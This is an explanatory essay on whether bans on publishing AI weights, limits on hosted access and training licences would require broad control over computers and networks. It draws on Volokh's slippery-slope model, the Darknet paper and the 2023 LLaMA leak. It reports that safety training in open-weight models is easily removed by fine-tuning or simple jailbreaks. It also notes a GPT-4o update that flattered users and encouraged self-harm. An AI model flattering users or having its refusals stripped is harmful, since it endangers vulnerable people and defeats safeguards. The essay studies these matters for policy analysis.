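# Do limits on distributing AI models require broad control over devices, networks and code?

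## AI models, their weights and the rules proposed for them

Governments worried about what people might do with advanced AI can forbid companies to publish certain models, forbid providers to serve certain customers, or forbid anyone to train a very large model without permission. Each rule forbids one specific act and, in principle, leaves ordinary computer users alone. Critics doubt that the rules can stay this narrow. They argue that AI models are files, and that no government can control the spread of a file without broad powers over computers, networks and code. The strength of that argument depends heavily on what an AI model physically is and what its maker can still do about it after release.

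### From training run to file

AI models such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple connected units. The model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. A developer starts with useless values, feeds the network enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and has an algorithm adjust the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. This first stage, called pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. The report also gives the cost of developing a leading model from scratch as hundreds of millions of dollars. In a second stage, post-training, which takes less computing, developers turn the raw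 network into a usable assistant and train it to refuse harmful requests.

A trained model is stored as a file. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in October 2026, has 3 trillion parameters (roughly, its weights), according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At two bytes each, they would fill six terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Limits on distribution are hard to enforce partly because a leading model costs a fortune to make but almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy has most of what the training paid for.

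Running a model is harder than storing it, because the weights must be in fast memory while the chips compute an answer. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least one server full of data-centre chips. Few people own such a machine, though many could rent one. Compression reduces the hardware needed. The simplest method, quantisation, rounds each weight to fewer digits. At half a byte per weight, six terabytes become one and a half, usually with a modest loss of quality. Distillation goes further by training a small "student" model to imitate the answers of a large "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model. The student needs only the teacher's answers, so the method also works on models whose weights never left the company.

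*Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 measurement showing that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that pattern still holds, a model as capable as today's data-centre models will run on a gaming computer before the end of 2027. That would make it harder to enforce a rule at data centres alone.

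Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further. This process, called fine-tuning, takes a small fraction of the computing used in the original training. People use it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, and also to stop them from refusing requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They argue that fine-tuning with enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this tedious.

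### What the maker can still do after release

A hosted model runs on a provider's computers. The user sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back, without access to the weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. Some providers offer something in between, letting customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. "Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". It normally implies that the developer has also released the training code and data under a permissive licence, which most publishers of weights do not do.

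Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on October 23, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by November 4, as Willison (2026) noted on launch day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. For twelve days, Moonshot could monitor what customers asked, change the model, refuse customers or shut the model down. It published the weights on schedule, and since November 4 it has had those powers only over people who use its own servers.

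Monitoring is the first safeguard lost when a developer publishes a model's weights. A hosted provider can filter requests and answers, check who its customers are and ban those who misuse the service. A publisher of weights can include the same filters, but users can leave them out. The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains, but recent tests give little reason to rely on it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests models, reports that evaluators got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, by asking again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe tests by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of another Chinese open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Simple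 techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic sells a competing hosted model and the comparison favours it, but AISI, which has no model to sell, also found refusals easy to get past.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to patch every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned all users to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released later that year. Casper and colleagues counted over 3 million downloads of that model a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The publisher of an open-weight model can offer a corrected version, but it cannot make users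 install it or recall the copies already made.

Publishers also rely on contract law, often attaching licence terms that prohibit certain uses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) think these terms are often hard to enforce. They cite Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

Many users want this loss of control. According to AISI, an organisation can run the model privately without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a particular task, and build on it without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Developers also have commercial reasons to publish them. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, demand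 had overwhelmed its computers and it stopped taking new subscribers. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their computers and share the load. A rule against publishing would therefore remove these benefits even if it worked perfectly.

### Three kinds of narrow rule

**Bans on publishing weights** are meant to stop criminals and hostile states from getting permanent access to a model without safeguards that can help them break into computer networks or build weapons. The duty falls on the developer, and a government could extend it to intermediaries such as the sites that host the files. One softer version, proposed by Özcan and colleagues, uses tiers and lets a developer publish a model once a rigorous risk assessment shows that the dangers are manageable. They write that, without a common standard, one company judges a model too dangerous to publish while another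 publishes something similar after minimal evaluation.

People disagree about how much harm such a ban would prevent. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious attackers can do, though they grant that it also helps defenders. Epoch AI's researchers had the same model study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, and it turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued by contrast that a leak of Anthropic's strongest hacking model of April 2026 would have looked like existing trouble speeding up, not a new kind of danger. After a run of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by that view but admitted he was nervous about it. He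 makes a good point that a working exploit is only one step in an attack, but that argument is about the past few months, and the models keep improving.

**Limits on who may use a hosted model** are meant to keep the strongest abilities away from dangerous users while letting trusted ones use them. Anthropic voluntarily limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model Lambert had in mind, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself. It gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A legal limit would make such selection compulsory. The provider is the natural enforcer because every request passes through its machines. Its main tool is the identity check, which banks call "know your customer", but people can still lie about who they are or buy access through someone else.

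**Limits on unlicensed training** are meant to prevent a dangerous model from being created before anyone outside the company has examined it. They usually apply above a certain amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They have an obvious chokepoint, a place that most of the activity must pass through and few parties control, because tens of thousands of specialised chips are hard to buy or power in secret. But Bengio and colleagues observe that distillation and methods for spreading a training run over many sites have made many projects less dependent on large central facilities.

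The three depend on each other. A limit on who may use a hosted model has little effect once anyone can download an equally good one. By late September 2026, five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, its researchers were writing that similarly capable models had arrived.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In general ability, the best open-weight model in December 2026 was about three months behind the best closed model (one whose maker keeps the weights private). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier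 Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before.

The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until somebody publishes a better model, so any figure depends on the date it is measured. Several flagship open-weight releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at launch. On a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months over the first part of 2026. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

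The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where the worry is most concrete. Barry puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI on October 16, 2026. GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March (157) and April (162), while the best closed models scored 171. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The comparison also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. In July, AISI tested an earlier GLM model on its own hacking exercises and measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

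Defenders with early access to a closed model can use a lead of a few months to repair software before attackers get an equally capable one, and a rule that lengthened the lead would give them more time. But the open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 are both Chinese. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi. An American ban on publishing weights could have stopped Ergo's release, but anyone in America with an internet connection could still have downloaded the better Chinese model. To prevent that, a government would have to act on the site that hosts the file, the network that carries it or the owner of the machine that runs it, rather than on the developer. Can governments enforce such rules at a few companies, or must enforcement reach everyone's computers and connections?

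## The argument that narrow rules lead to sweeping enforcement

Critics think a ban on publishing dangerous model weights could lead to government inspection of home computers, even though few supporters of the ban want that. They expect people to break the ban and each breach to increase support for stronger powers. Twenty years before governments began debating licences for AI models, the American law professor Eugene Volokh used an example about marijuana and some simple arithmetic to explain how a ban can lead to stronger enforcement powers.

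### How voters reach a law they would have rejected

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2003), Volokh defines a slippery slope broadly, as any situation in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. A need not logically imply B. Even if a sensible person could draw a line between the two, the people who vote later may draw it somewhere else.

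The need for enforcement is one of several ways a slippery slope can happen. Volokh gives an example that he later reprinted on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, as *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*. Marijuana starts out legal, and voters can keep it legal, ban it and enforce the ban lightly, or ban it and enforce the ban harshly, with intrusive searches and strict penalties. Some voters like light enforcement least. They would rather keep marijuana legal, but if it is banned, they prefer harsh enforcement because they think a law that everyone ignores teaches people to ignore other laws too. Volokh sorts the voters into six groups and supposes that any change in the law needs 55% of the vote.

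| Group | Share | Ranking, best to worst | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | legal, light ban, harsh ban | Leave marijuana alone |
| 2 | 20% | legal, harsh ban, light ban | A ban is a mistake, but an ignored ban is worse |
| 3 | 20% | light ban, legal, harsh ban | Some restriction is good, harsh enforcement is very bad |
| 4 | 10% | light ban, harsh ban, legal | Some restriction is good, no restriction is very bad |
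| 5 | 10% | harsh ban, legal, light ban | Marijuana is bad, but an ignored ban is worse |
| 6 | 30% | harsh ban, light ban, legal | Do everything possible to stop marijuana |

A proposal to go straight from legal marijuana to the harsh ban wins groups 4, 5 and 6, which is 10 + 10 + 30 = 50%, and fails. The light ban wins groups 3, 4 and 6, which is 20 + 10 + 30 = 60%, and passes. A proposal to move from light to harsh enforcement then wins groups 2, 5 and 6, which is 20 + 10 + 30 = 60%, and also passes. A vote to make marijuana legal again would win only groups 1, 2 and 3, or 50%, and fail. The voters have reached a law in two steps that they would have rejected in a single vote, though nobody's preferences changed. The 20% in group 2 prefer legal marijuana to either ban, but they prefer the harsh ban to the light one.

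Volokh made up these shares and calls the model stylised. He adds that group 2 could be tiny, and says the same thing happens with shares of 42, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 54%. That version is less impressive, because 54% of voters wanted the harsh ban from the start and the slope only adds the last percentage point they need. The slope also requires opponents who only mildly dislike the law, since, as Volokh says, people who think a law is extremely bad would rather see it flouted than enforced.

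He thinks it is fairly common for people to want a law enforced even if they did not want it passed. A ban may change what people believe about the conduct it prohibits, and people resent lawbreakers who get away with it. A ban also leads law-abiding dealers to quit, and the criminals who replace them are easier to dislike. (A ban on publishing weights would probably have the same effect, leaving publication to anonymous uploaders and foreign companies.) Some people follow a rule of thumb that more enforcement is better than less, or that a goal should not be abandoned once it is set. Politicians fear looking like quitters, and both they and voters dislike admitting that the law was a mistake.

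Volokh uses the former US president William Howard Taft as a historical example. Taft opposed Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, because he thought it would be difficult or impossible to enforce. Once it was law, he was willing as chief justice to uphold warrantless wiretaps and to let state and federal authorities prosecute the same person for the same crime. But Americans repealed Prohibition after thirteen years, and many states have since legalised marijuana. Reversing such policies is slow, but more feasible than the arithmetic suggests.

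### The same vote on a ban on publishing weights

The table below applies Volokh's model to AI, using the shares he invented for illustration. The narrow ban forbids developers to publish certain weights. Broad enforcement also requires internet providers to block downloads of forbidden models and computer makers to stop their machines from running them.

| Group | Attitude | No rule → narrow ban | Narrow ban → broad enforcement | No rule → broad enforcement |
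|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone should be free to publish a model | | | |
| 2 | The ban is unwise, but a ban that everyone evades is worse | | 20% | |
| 3 | Restrain developers, but leave people's computers alone | 20% | | |
| 4 | Restrain developers, and accept broad enforcement if the alternative is no rule | 10% | | 10% |
| 5 | Stop dangerous models properly or not at all | | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | Do whatever it takes to stop dangerous models | 30% | 30% | 30% |
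| **In favour** | | **60%, passes** | **60%, passes** | **50%, fails** |

Harsh marijuana enforcement mainly affects people who use or sell marijuana, though searches also affect others. Controls on computers would affect nearly everyone, so group 2 might be smaller in this case. If more than a quarter of its members came to prefer a ban that people evade over controls on computers, support for broad enforcement would fall below 55%, and the narrow ban would not lead to broad enforcement.

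A serious attack carried out with a downloaded model would push governments toward broad enforcement, whether or not a narrow ban existed. In the table, moving straight from no rule to broad enforcement is only five points short. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes often about AI risk, expects something like this in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He predicts that governments will do little before the first AI-assisted disaster and then ban open-weight models in a panic. This is a guess about politics, based on the reactions to the September 11 attacks and COVID, but it is plausible. It weakens the case for refusing a narrow rule to avoid broad controls, since a country could still end up with those controls, adopted in a panic.

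Volokh addresses his advice to people like those in group 3, who want the narrow rule and fear what follows. He suggests four questions:

1. What enforcement problems might arise after the rule passes?
2. What new proposal might become more popular as a way to fight those problems?
3. Is that proposal harmful enough, and likely enough, to justify opposing the original rule?
4. Can supporters reduce the risk, for example by coupling the rule with assurances that the later proposal will fail?

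The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* describes how, without safeguards, voters may reject a rule that most of them think is good solely because they fear it will lead to a worse one. Volokh's remedy is a constitutional right that blocks the feared law, so that people who trust the courts to protect the right can support modest limits. An ordinary law exempting home computers would offer less protection, since a majority large enough to pass broad enforcement could also repeal the exemption.

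The same post describes how one law can also help bring about another by making it easier to enforce. For instance, police could use a register of gun owners to find out whose homes to search if the government later banned guns. A register of people who own powerful chips could help a government in the same way, even if everyone on it had obeyed every rule.

### A political claim and a technical claim

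Volokh makes a prediction about politics, that people who see a law flouted will vote to enforce it more harshly. His argument holds even if those voters are wrong to think that harsh enforcement works or that nothing milder would. Much of the debate about AI instead concerns a technical claim, that a rule against publishing or training a model cannot achieve its purpose without broad control over computers, networks or code.

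Whether a rule needs broad controls to be effective is a separate question from whether governments will impose them. Governments could cut speeding sharply by requiring a device in every car that keeps it within the speed limit, but most have long preferred to tolerate some speeding. Conversely, a frightened legislature might order internet providers to filter everyone's traffic when a few court orders against file hosts would have been enough.

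People who argue about AI rules often switch between the technical claim and the political claim, but the two lead to different conclusions. A narrow rule may turn out weak or useless if only the technical claim is true, but nobody's computer comes under new control. If only the political claim is true, the country can end up with intrusive powers it never needed.

### The five premises

The full argument against a narrow rule combines the two claims with a judgement about drawbacks. It has five premises, and each could be refuted in a different way.

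1. **Evasion.** People will keep doing a substantial amount of what the rule forbids. Evidence that nearly everyone complies would refute this, as would evidence that the forbidden act needs equipment that evaders cannot get.
2. **Intolerable evasion.** The remaining evasion defeats the rule's purpose. To refute this, one would have to show that the rule still does its job at the evasion rate that actually remains. A rule meant to delay the spread of a model can survive leaks that would ruin a rule meant to keep the model from every terrorist forever.
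3. **No narrow remedy.** Reducing the evasion to a tolerable level requires control over general-purpose devices, networks or code. A working chokepoint would refute this, because pressure on a few companies would then be enough.
4. **Political escalation.** Governments would impose that control rather than tolerate the evasion, move the rule to a place where it is easier to enforce, or repeal it. The best evidence against this would be a record of governments facing widespread evasion and choosing one of the other three.
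5. **Net harm.** The harm of the control outweighs the benefit of the rule. This fails if the danger is grave enough, or if the controls turn out much milder than critics fear.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three. They are not independent, since heavy evasion makes a narrow remedy harder to find and voters angrier. Even a one-in-three chance of pervasive control over computers would still be a strong reason for caution. The answer can also differ between rules about publishing, customers and training.

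### Whether home computers undermine limits on training

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a proposal to license the developers of the most capable models. Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches people to build neural networks. He argues that a model is a general-purpose tool like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that a person with full access will not misuse it. In his view, the regulator must therefore keep the weights away from people and let them use only a restricted service. This, he argues, gives everyone left out a strong motive to steal the weights or train their own model.

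Howard argues that limits on training compute will not stop people who want to get around them. Gaming computers contain the same kind of chip that developers use for training and, at the time he wrote, had more total computing capacity than the world had devoted to AI. Volunteers could pool these machines over the internet, as they did for Folding@Home, which simulates proteins, and SETI@Home, which searched radio signals for signs of alien life. A regulator would have to put monitoring into every chip, because if one manufacturer were exempt, everybody who wanted to evade the rule would buy its chips. Howard concludes that only bombing data centres and monitoring all computers worldwide could achieve the compliance that the licensing proposal assumes.

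He quotes Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, in support. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, wrote that fully enforcing rules through hardware would mean watching what ordinary people do on their own computers, which he called highly unacceptable. Shavit was discussing rules against misusing existing models, and he raised the problem to explain why his own plan takes a different approach. His plan monitors how developers create the largest models, and it covers only specialised data-centre chips.

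Under Shavit's plan, each of these chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a record of every training run, and inspectors check a random sample of chips to confirm that the snapshots match the records. Governments also track chip sales so that nobody can secretly stockpile them. Shavit admits that the plan would miss hundreds of thousands of chips already sold, as well as small training runs.

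The two men therefore disagree about whether home computers can replace data centres for the largest training runs. So far the evidence favours Shavit. Training one model across many chips requires them to exchange data constantly, and gaming cards do this much more slowly than data-centre chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report on regulating AI through its hardware, called training on huge numbers of scattered machines technically infeasible at the time, though it found no fundamental reason why this must remain so. Leading developers still depend on data centres in 2026. Spreading a run over several data centres has become easier, but spreading one over a million home computers would be much harder.

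If data centres remain necessary, the rule can be very narrow. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. It cites Howard's worry about centralised power and recommends exempting consumer hardware, limiting what regulators may demand and providing for review by courts. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, called for identity checks on foreign customers renting enough computing power to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. That much computing power cost at least $100 million, so no ordinary user would have come near the threshold.

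Howard's argument is stronger for models that already exist. Shavit concedes that once someone has trained a forbidden model, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer graphics cards, and he leaves that problem to others. His reply to Howard works for limits on training but does little to defend bans on publishing. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, defends those bans by answering that governments can act on model-sharing sites and cloud providers.

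### Falling costs and widening rules

Falling costs, as well as voters' anger at lawbreakers, could widen a rule. A given ability gets cheaper every year, so a rule aimed at it has to cover more and more people even if all of them obey. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue against "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including licences and bans on open-weight models. They say that the knowledge needed to build good models is already widespread, and that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. They write that keeping restrictions effective "would require increasingly draconian measures", but do not specify what these would be.

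Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains the process better in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She separates rules aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any moment, from rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Frontier models keep getting more expensive to train. The first model to have a fixed capability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a high-end gaming laptop can often run a model that has it within a couple of years.

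Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. As the amount fell, the controls would become more invasive and less effective. She thinks rules against terrorist misuse of AI have this problem, but chip export controls meant to limit who can build the largest clusters do not.

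Researchers who favour hardware controls largely accept the trend. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes that computing becomes somewhat harder to govern each year, and that many risky capabilities will become available on hardware it proposes to leave unregulated. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) lists small models and decentralised processes among five developments that undermine policies built around large data centres. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) think that controlling which systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

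However, they draw a different conclusion from Howard's. None of them recommends extending controls to laptops as the capability reaches them. The hardware report recommends using the time that controls provide to build defences against capabilities that will spread anyway, and Bernardi and colleagues call for more work on adaptation. Toner calls the lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", and would use it to repair software and to stockpile protective equipment against pandemics. She supports limited efforts to lengthen the lag, but not trying to prevent the spread indefinitely.

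This is probably the best reply to the falling-cost version of the argument, because a rule that is only meant to gain time does not have to grow. But governments have to end the rule when the time is up, and Volokh's reasons why rules persist suggest that they will find this hard, particularly if the defences are late. Toner warns that with fast progress the buffer may be too short to avoid catastrophe, and officials would be most tempted to extend the controls in that situation.

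### Whether governments would go that far

Kapoor and Narayanan add a political claim in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that governments would have to restrict open-weight models, and even access to capable hosted ones, to enforce nonproliferation. They call this a slippery slope and challenge supporters to say where they would stop, for example whether they would accept approval for every new model or limits on researchers moving between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan think it is reasonable to expect that supporters who cannot answer will keep demanding more.

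The concern that narrow limits on AI models will lead to sweeping enforcement is fair. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" addressed it in 2024 by excluding consumer hardware from the controls it proposed. But Eugene Volokh's account of slippery slopes suggests that this exclusion might not last, because the researchers who proposed it will not be the people voting on later rules.

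Two of the three historical examples in the same essay ended with less control than officials first wanted, which counts against the view that escalation is inevitable. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a US senator proposed to criminalise distributing any bomb-making information online, but the law that Congress eventually passed covers only people who knowingly aid a crime. The government also restricted encryption software and later relaxed the restrictions. In the third example, Kapoor and Narayanan say that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped to expand surveillance by the FBI.

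Some critics doubt that governments would impose the controls at all. Adam Thierer wrote *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. He predicts that countries investing heavily in AI will ignore calls to limit their computing power, and that no global body could persuade them all to accept surveillance. He also warns of repressive control over communications and movement, in answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks mass surveillance might be worth its dangers if it saved humanity. Thierer argues that officials would have to watch scientists in real time, since the same research can have good and bad uses. Both claims may be sound, but if governments refuse to impose surveillance, the narrow rule will fail for lack of enforcement and the repression he warns of won't happen.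 Thierer could reply that some countries would impose surveillance at home while others refused, so some people would live under repressive controls and the rule would still go unenforced elsewhere.

In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander rejects the surveillance comparison, at least for chips. He likens proposed chip rules to American rules for potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these medicines and the pharmacies that buy from them register with the government and accept inspections. Alexander asks why extra paperwork for chip factories and large data-centre companies should be so much more dangerous than paperwork in other industries. The comparison is persuasive for rules confined to those companies. It shows that inspection alone does not create a police state, but it does not settle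 what happens if dangerous training becomes possible on ordinary computers.

The post, which defends chip regulation, does consider a future in which manufacturers modify phone and laptop chips so that they cannot train AI. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quoted that line and objected that it would restrict what people may do with their own computers. If a law required the modification, it would be a device mandate, a legal duty to build a restriction into every machine of a given kind. Such a mandate is one of the outcomes critics of narrow rules have in mind.

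## Why a released or leaked model cannot be recalled

An AI model is a file, and nobody has found a way to recall a file that strangers have copied. This seems to make models a clear example of the argument's first premise, that people will keep doing a substantial amount of what a rule forbids. But the survival of a few copies doesn't mean that many people use the model, and past attempts to remove files have worked better than the ease of copying would suggest.

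### What happens to the file

When a developer posts weights on a site such as Hugging Face, cloud companies and hobbyists start downloading them the same day. Each download is a complete copy that works without any further connection to the developer. If the developer deletes the page that evening, nobody else can download the weights from it, but everyone who already has a copy keeps it. A government that bans the model has the same problem. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a 2026 Just Security essay, favours American restrictions on Chinese models but describes a rushed ban as bound to fail, partly because no prohibition can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

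Some of those people then upload the file again elsewhere. Most of these mirrors have innocent purposes, such as providing faster downloads from a nearby server or preserving the exact version a researcher used in an experiment. But once there are mirrors in several countries, no single court can order all of them to close.

People can also share a file without a central host. In a peer-to-peer system such as BitTorrent, software cuts the file into small pieces, and each person who downloads a piece passes it on to others. Newcomers need only a link short enough to fit in a forum post. The file stays available as long as the connected machines hold one complete set of pieces between them. It can disappear if people lose interest and disconnect, even without a ban.

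*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes how people fine-tune a published model, compress it, merge it with others and upload the result, which somebody else then alters again. Public sites host millions of models, and a substantial share descend from a fairly small number of originals. After a few generations, a model may have a new name and no mention of where it came from.

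Altered copies of a forbidden model are hard to find automatically. Sites usually identify a file by its cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from every byte. Identical files always have the same hash, so a site can keep a list of forbidden hashes and quickly reject exact copies. But changing even one weight out of 3 trillion produces a completely different hash. Quantisation changes nearly every number in the file, and saving the same weights in another format also changes the bytes. The new file's hash won't be on the list, even though the model may behave almost exactly as before.

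A host could compare the weights themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a statistical test can often show that one model descends from another. This takes much more work than checking a hash, and only hosts that want to look will do it. It also fails for a distilled model, which need not share any weights with the model it imitates. Casper and colleagues list tracing the origins of models as an open technical problem.

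### The Darknet paper

The classic argument that this kind of copying cannot be stopped comes from four Microsoft engineers, who were thinking about music and films. In 2002, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital files without permission, from swapped discs to online services. (The word now usually refers to hidden parts of the internet.) They made three assumptions:

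1. Some of the people who receive a widely distributed file will have it in a form that they can copy.
2. People will copy a file if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people.

If all three hold, one leaked copy can supply everyone. Even if 99.9% of buyers cannot break the protection on a film disc, one of the others can break it and share an unprotected copy, which others can copy and pass on. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak if breaking it once breaks it everywhere, and their example is DVD encryption. The code for removing it spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools.

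An open-weight model's training to refuse harmful requests is weak in the same way. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Most users would not know how to do this, but they can download a version that someone else has altered.

Biddle and colleagues concluded that "the darknet-genie will not be put back into the bottle", but the rest of their paper is more qualified. A file-sharing network needs ways to bring in, carry, store and find files, and its users need machines to play them on. Lawyers had mostly attacked the means of finding files, with real success. Copyright owners threatened the universities and companies that hosted early websites full of music, and the sites soon disappeared. Napster left the songs on its users' computers but kept the index on its own. After courts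 made it police that index, the selection shrank and users left. Gnutella had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and anyone could look up their internet addresses.

The engineers expected that if lawyers closed every global network, people would go back to sharing files among friends, helped by cheap storage and encryption. Because circles of friends overlap, popular files would still reach most people who wanted them, though with poorer service than a global network provides. How well copy protection works therefore depends on how fast files spread. Even excellent protection would be useless if everyone could get every file instantly, while poor protection would be enough if people shared only within isolated groups. The paper calls for measurements of this speed but doesn't provide any.

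### Whether terabyte files spread in the same way

The leading open-weight model of December 2026 is six terabytes, more than a million times the size of a typical song. Biddle and colleagues thought size was very important. In 2002, most people had 56-kilobit-per-second modems, so a four-megabyte song took about ten minutes to download and a film compressed to 700 megabytes took 28 hours. Their paper describes people who downloaded films as very determined or very keen to save money.

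The best home connections are now thousands of times faster. At one gigabit per second, the full six-terabyte model takes about 13 hours to transfer, less than half the time that film took. A version compressed to 1.5 terabytes takes a little over three hours. At 100 megabits per second, the full model takes five and a half days, which is slow but feasible. The assumption about fast connections therefore holds for anyone with a good home connection.

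Supplying the file to others is harder, because many home connections send data much more slowly than they receive it. At 20 megabits per second, sending one full copy would take four weeks. A peer-to-peer network for smaller models would not have this bottleneck, but one for the largest models would probably depend on a few people with fast servers, as Gnutella did, and lawyers can find them.

The assumption about interest is weaker for models than for music. People still want songs from 1975, but few want a language model from 2023, since newer ones are better and often free. A forbidden model would lose most of its casual users within a year or two if legal models kept improving. That would do little to stop someone who wants the only model without safeguards that can do a particular dangerous thing.

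People who download a song already own a device that can play it, but few have the hardware at home to run the largest AI models. Governments can therefore also try to control access to that hardware.

Open-weight models meet the assumption about wide distribution by definition, but hosted models do not. Biddle and colleagues set aside military and industrial secrets because few people hold them, and a hosted model's weights are such an industrial secret, however many people use the service. The Darknet paper therefore explains why a leak of those weights would be so hard to reverse, but gives no reason to expect one.

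### LLaMA, 2023

On February 24, 2023, Meta tried something between hosting and publishing by offering LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to all four models on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. The largest model had 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the set came to about 240 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop drive. CyberScoop found several torrents in circulation within days, and someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

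Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked both to remove it. Hugging Face posted a public warning on one of the pages and invited the uploader and Meta to comment. Meta's notice to GitHub (2023), dated March 20, named one repository (a project folder), llama-dl, which helped people download the weights. Meta added that most of the repository's forks, which are copies made by other users, infringed to the same extent. GitHub then applied the notice to llama-dl and all its forks, 403 repositories in total.

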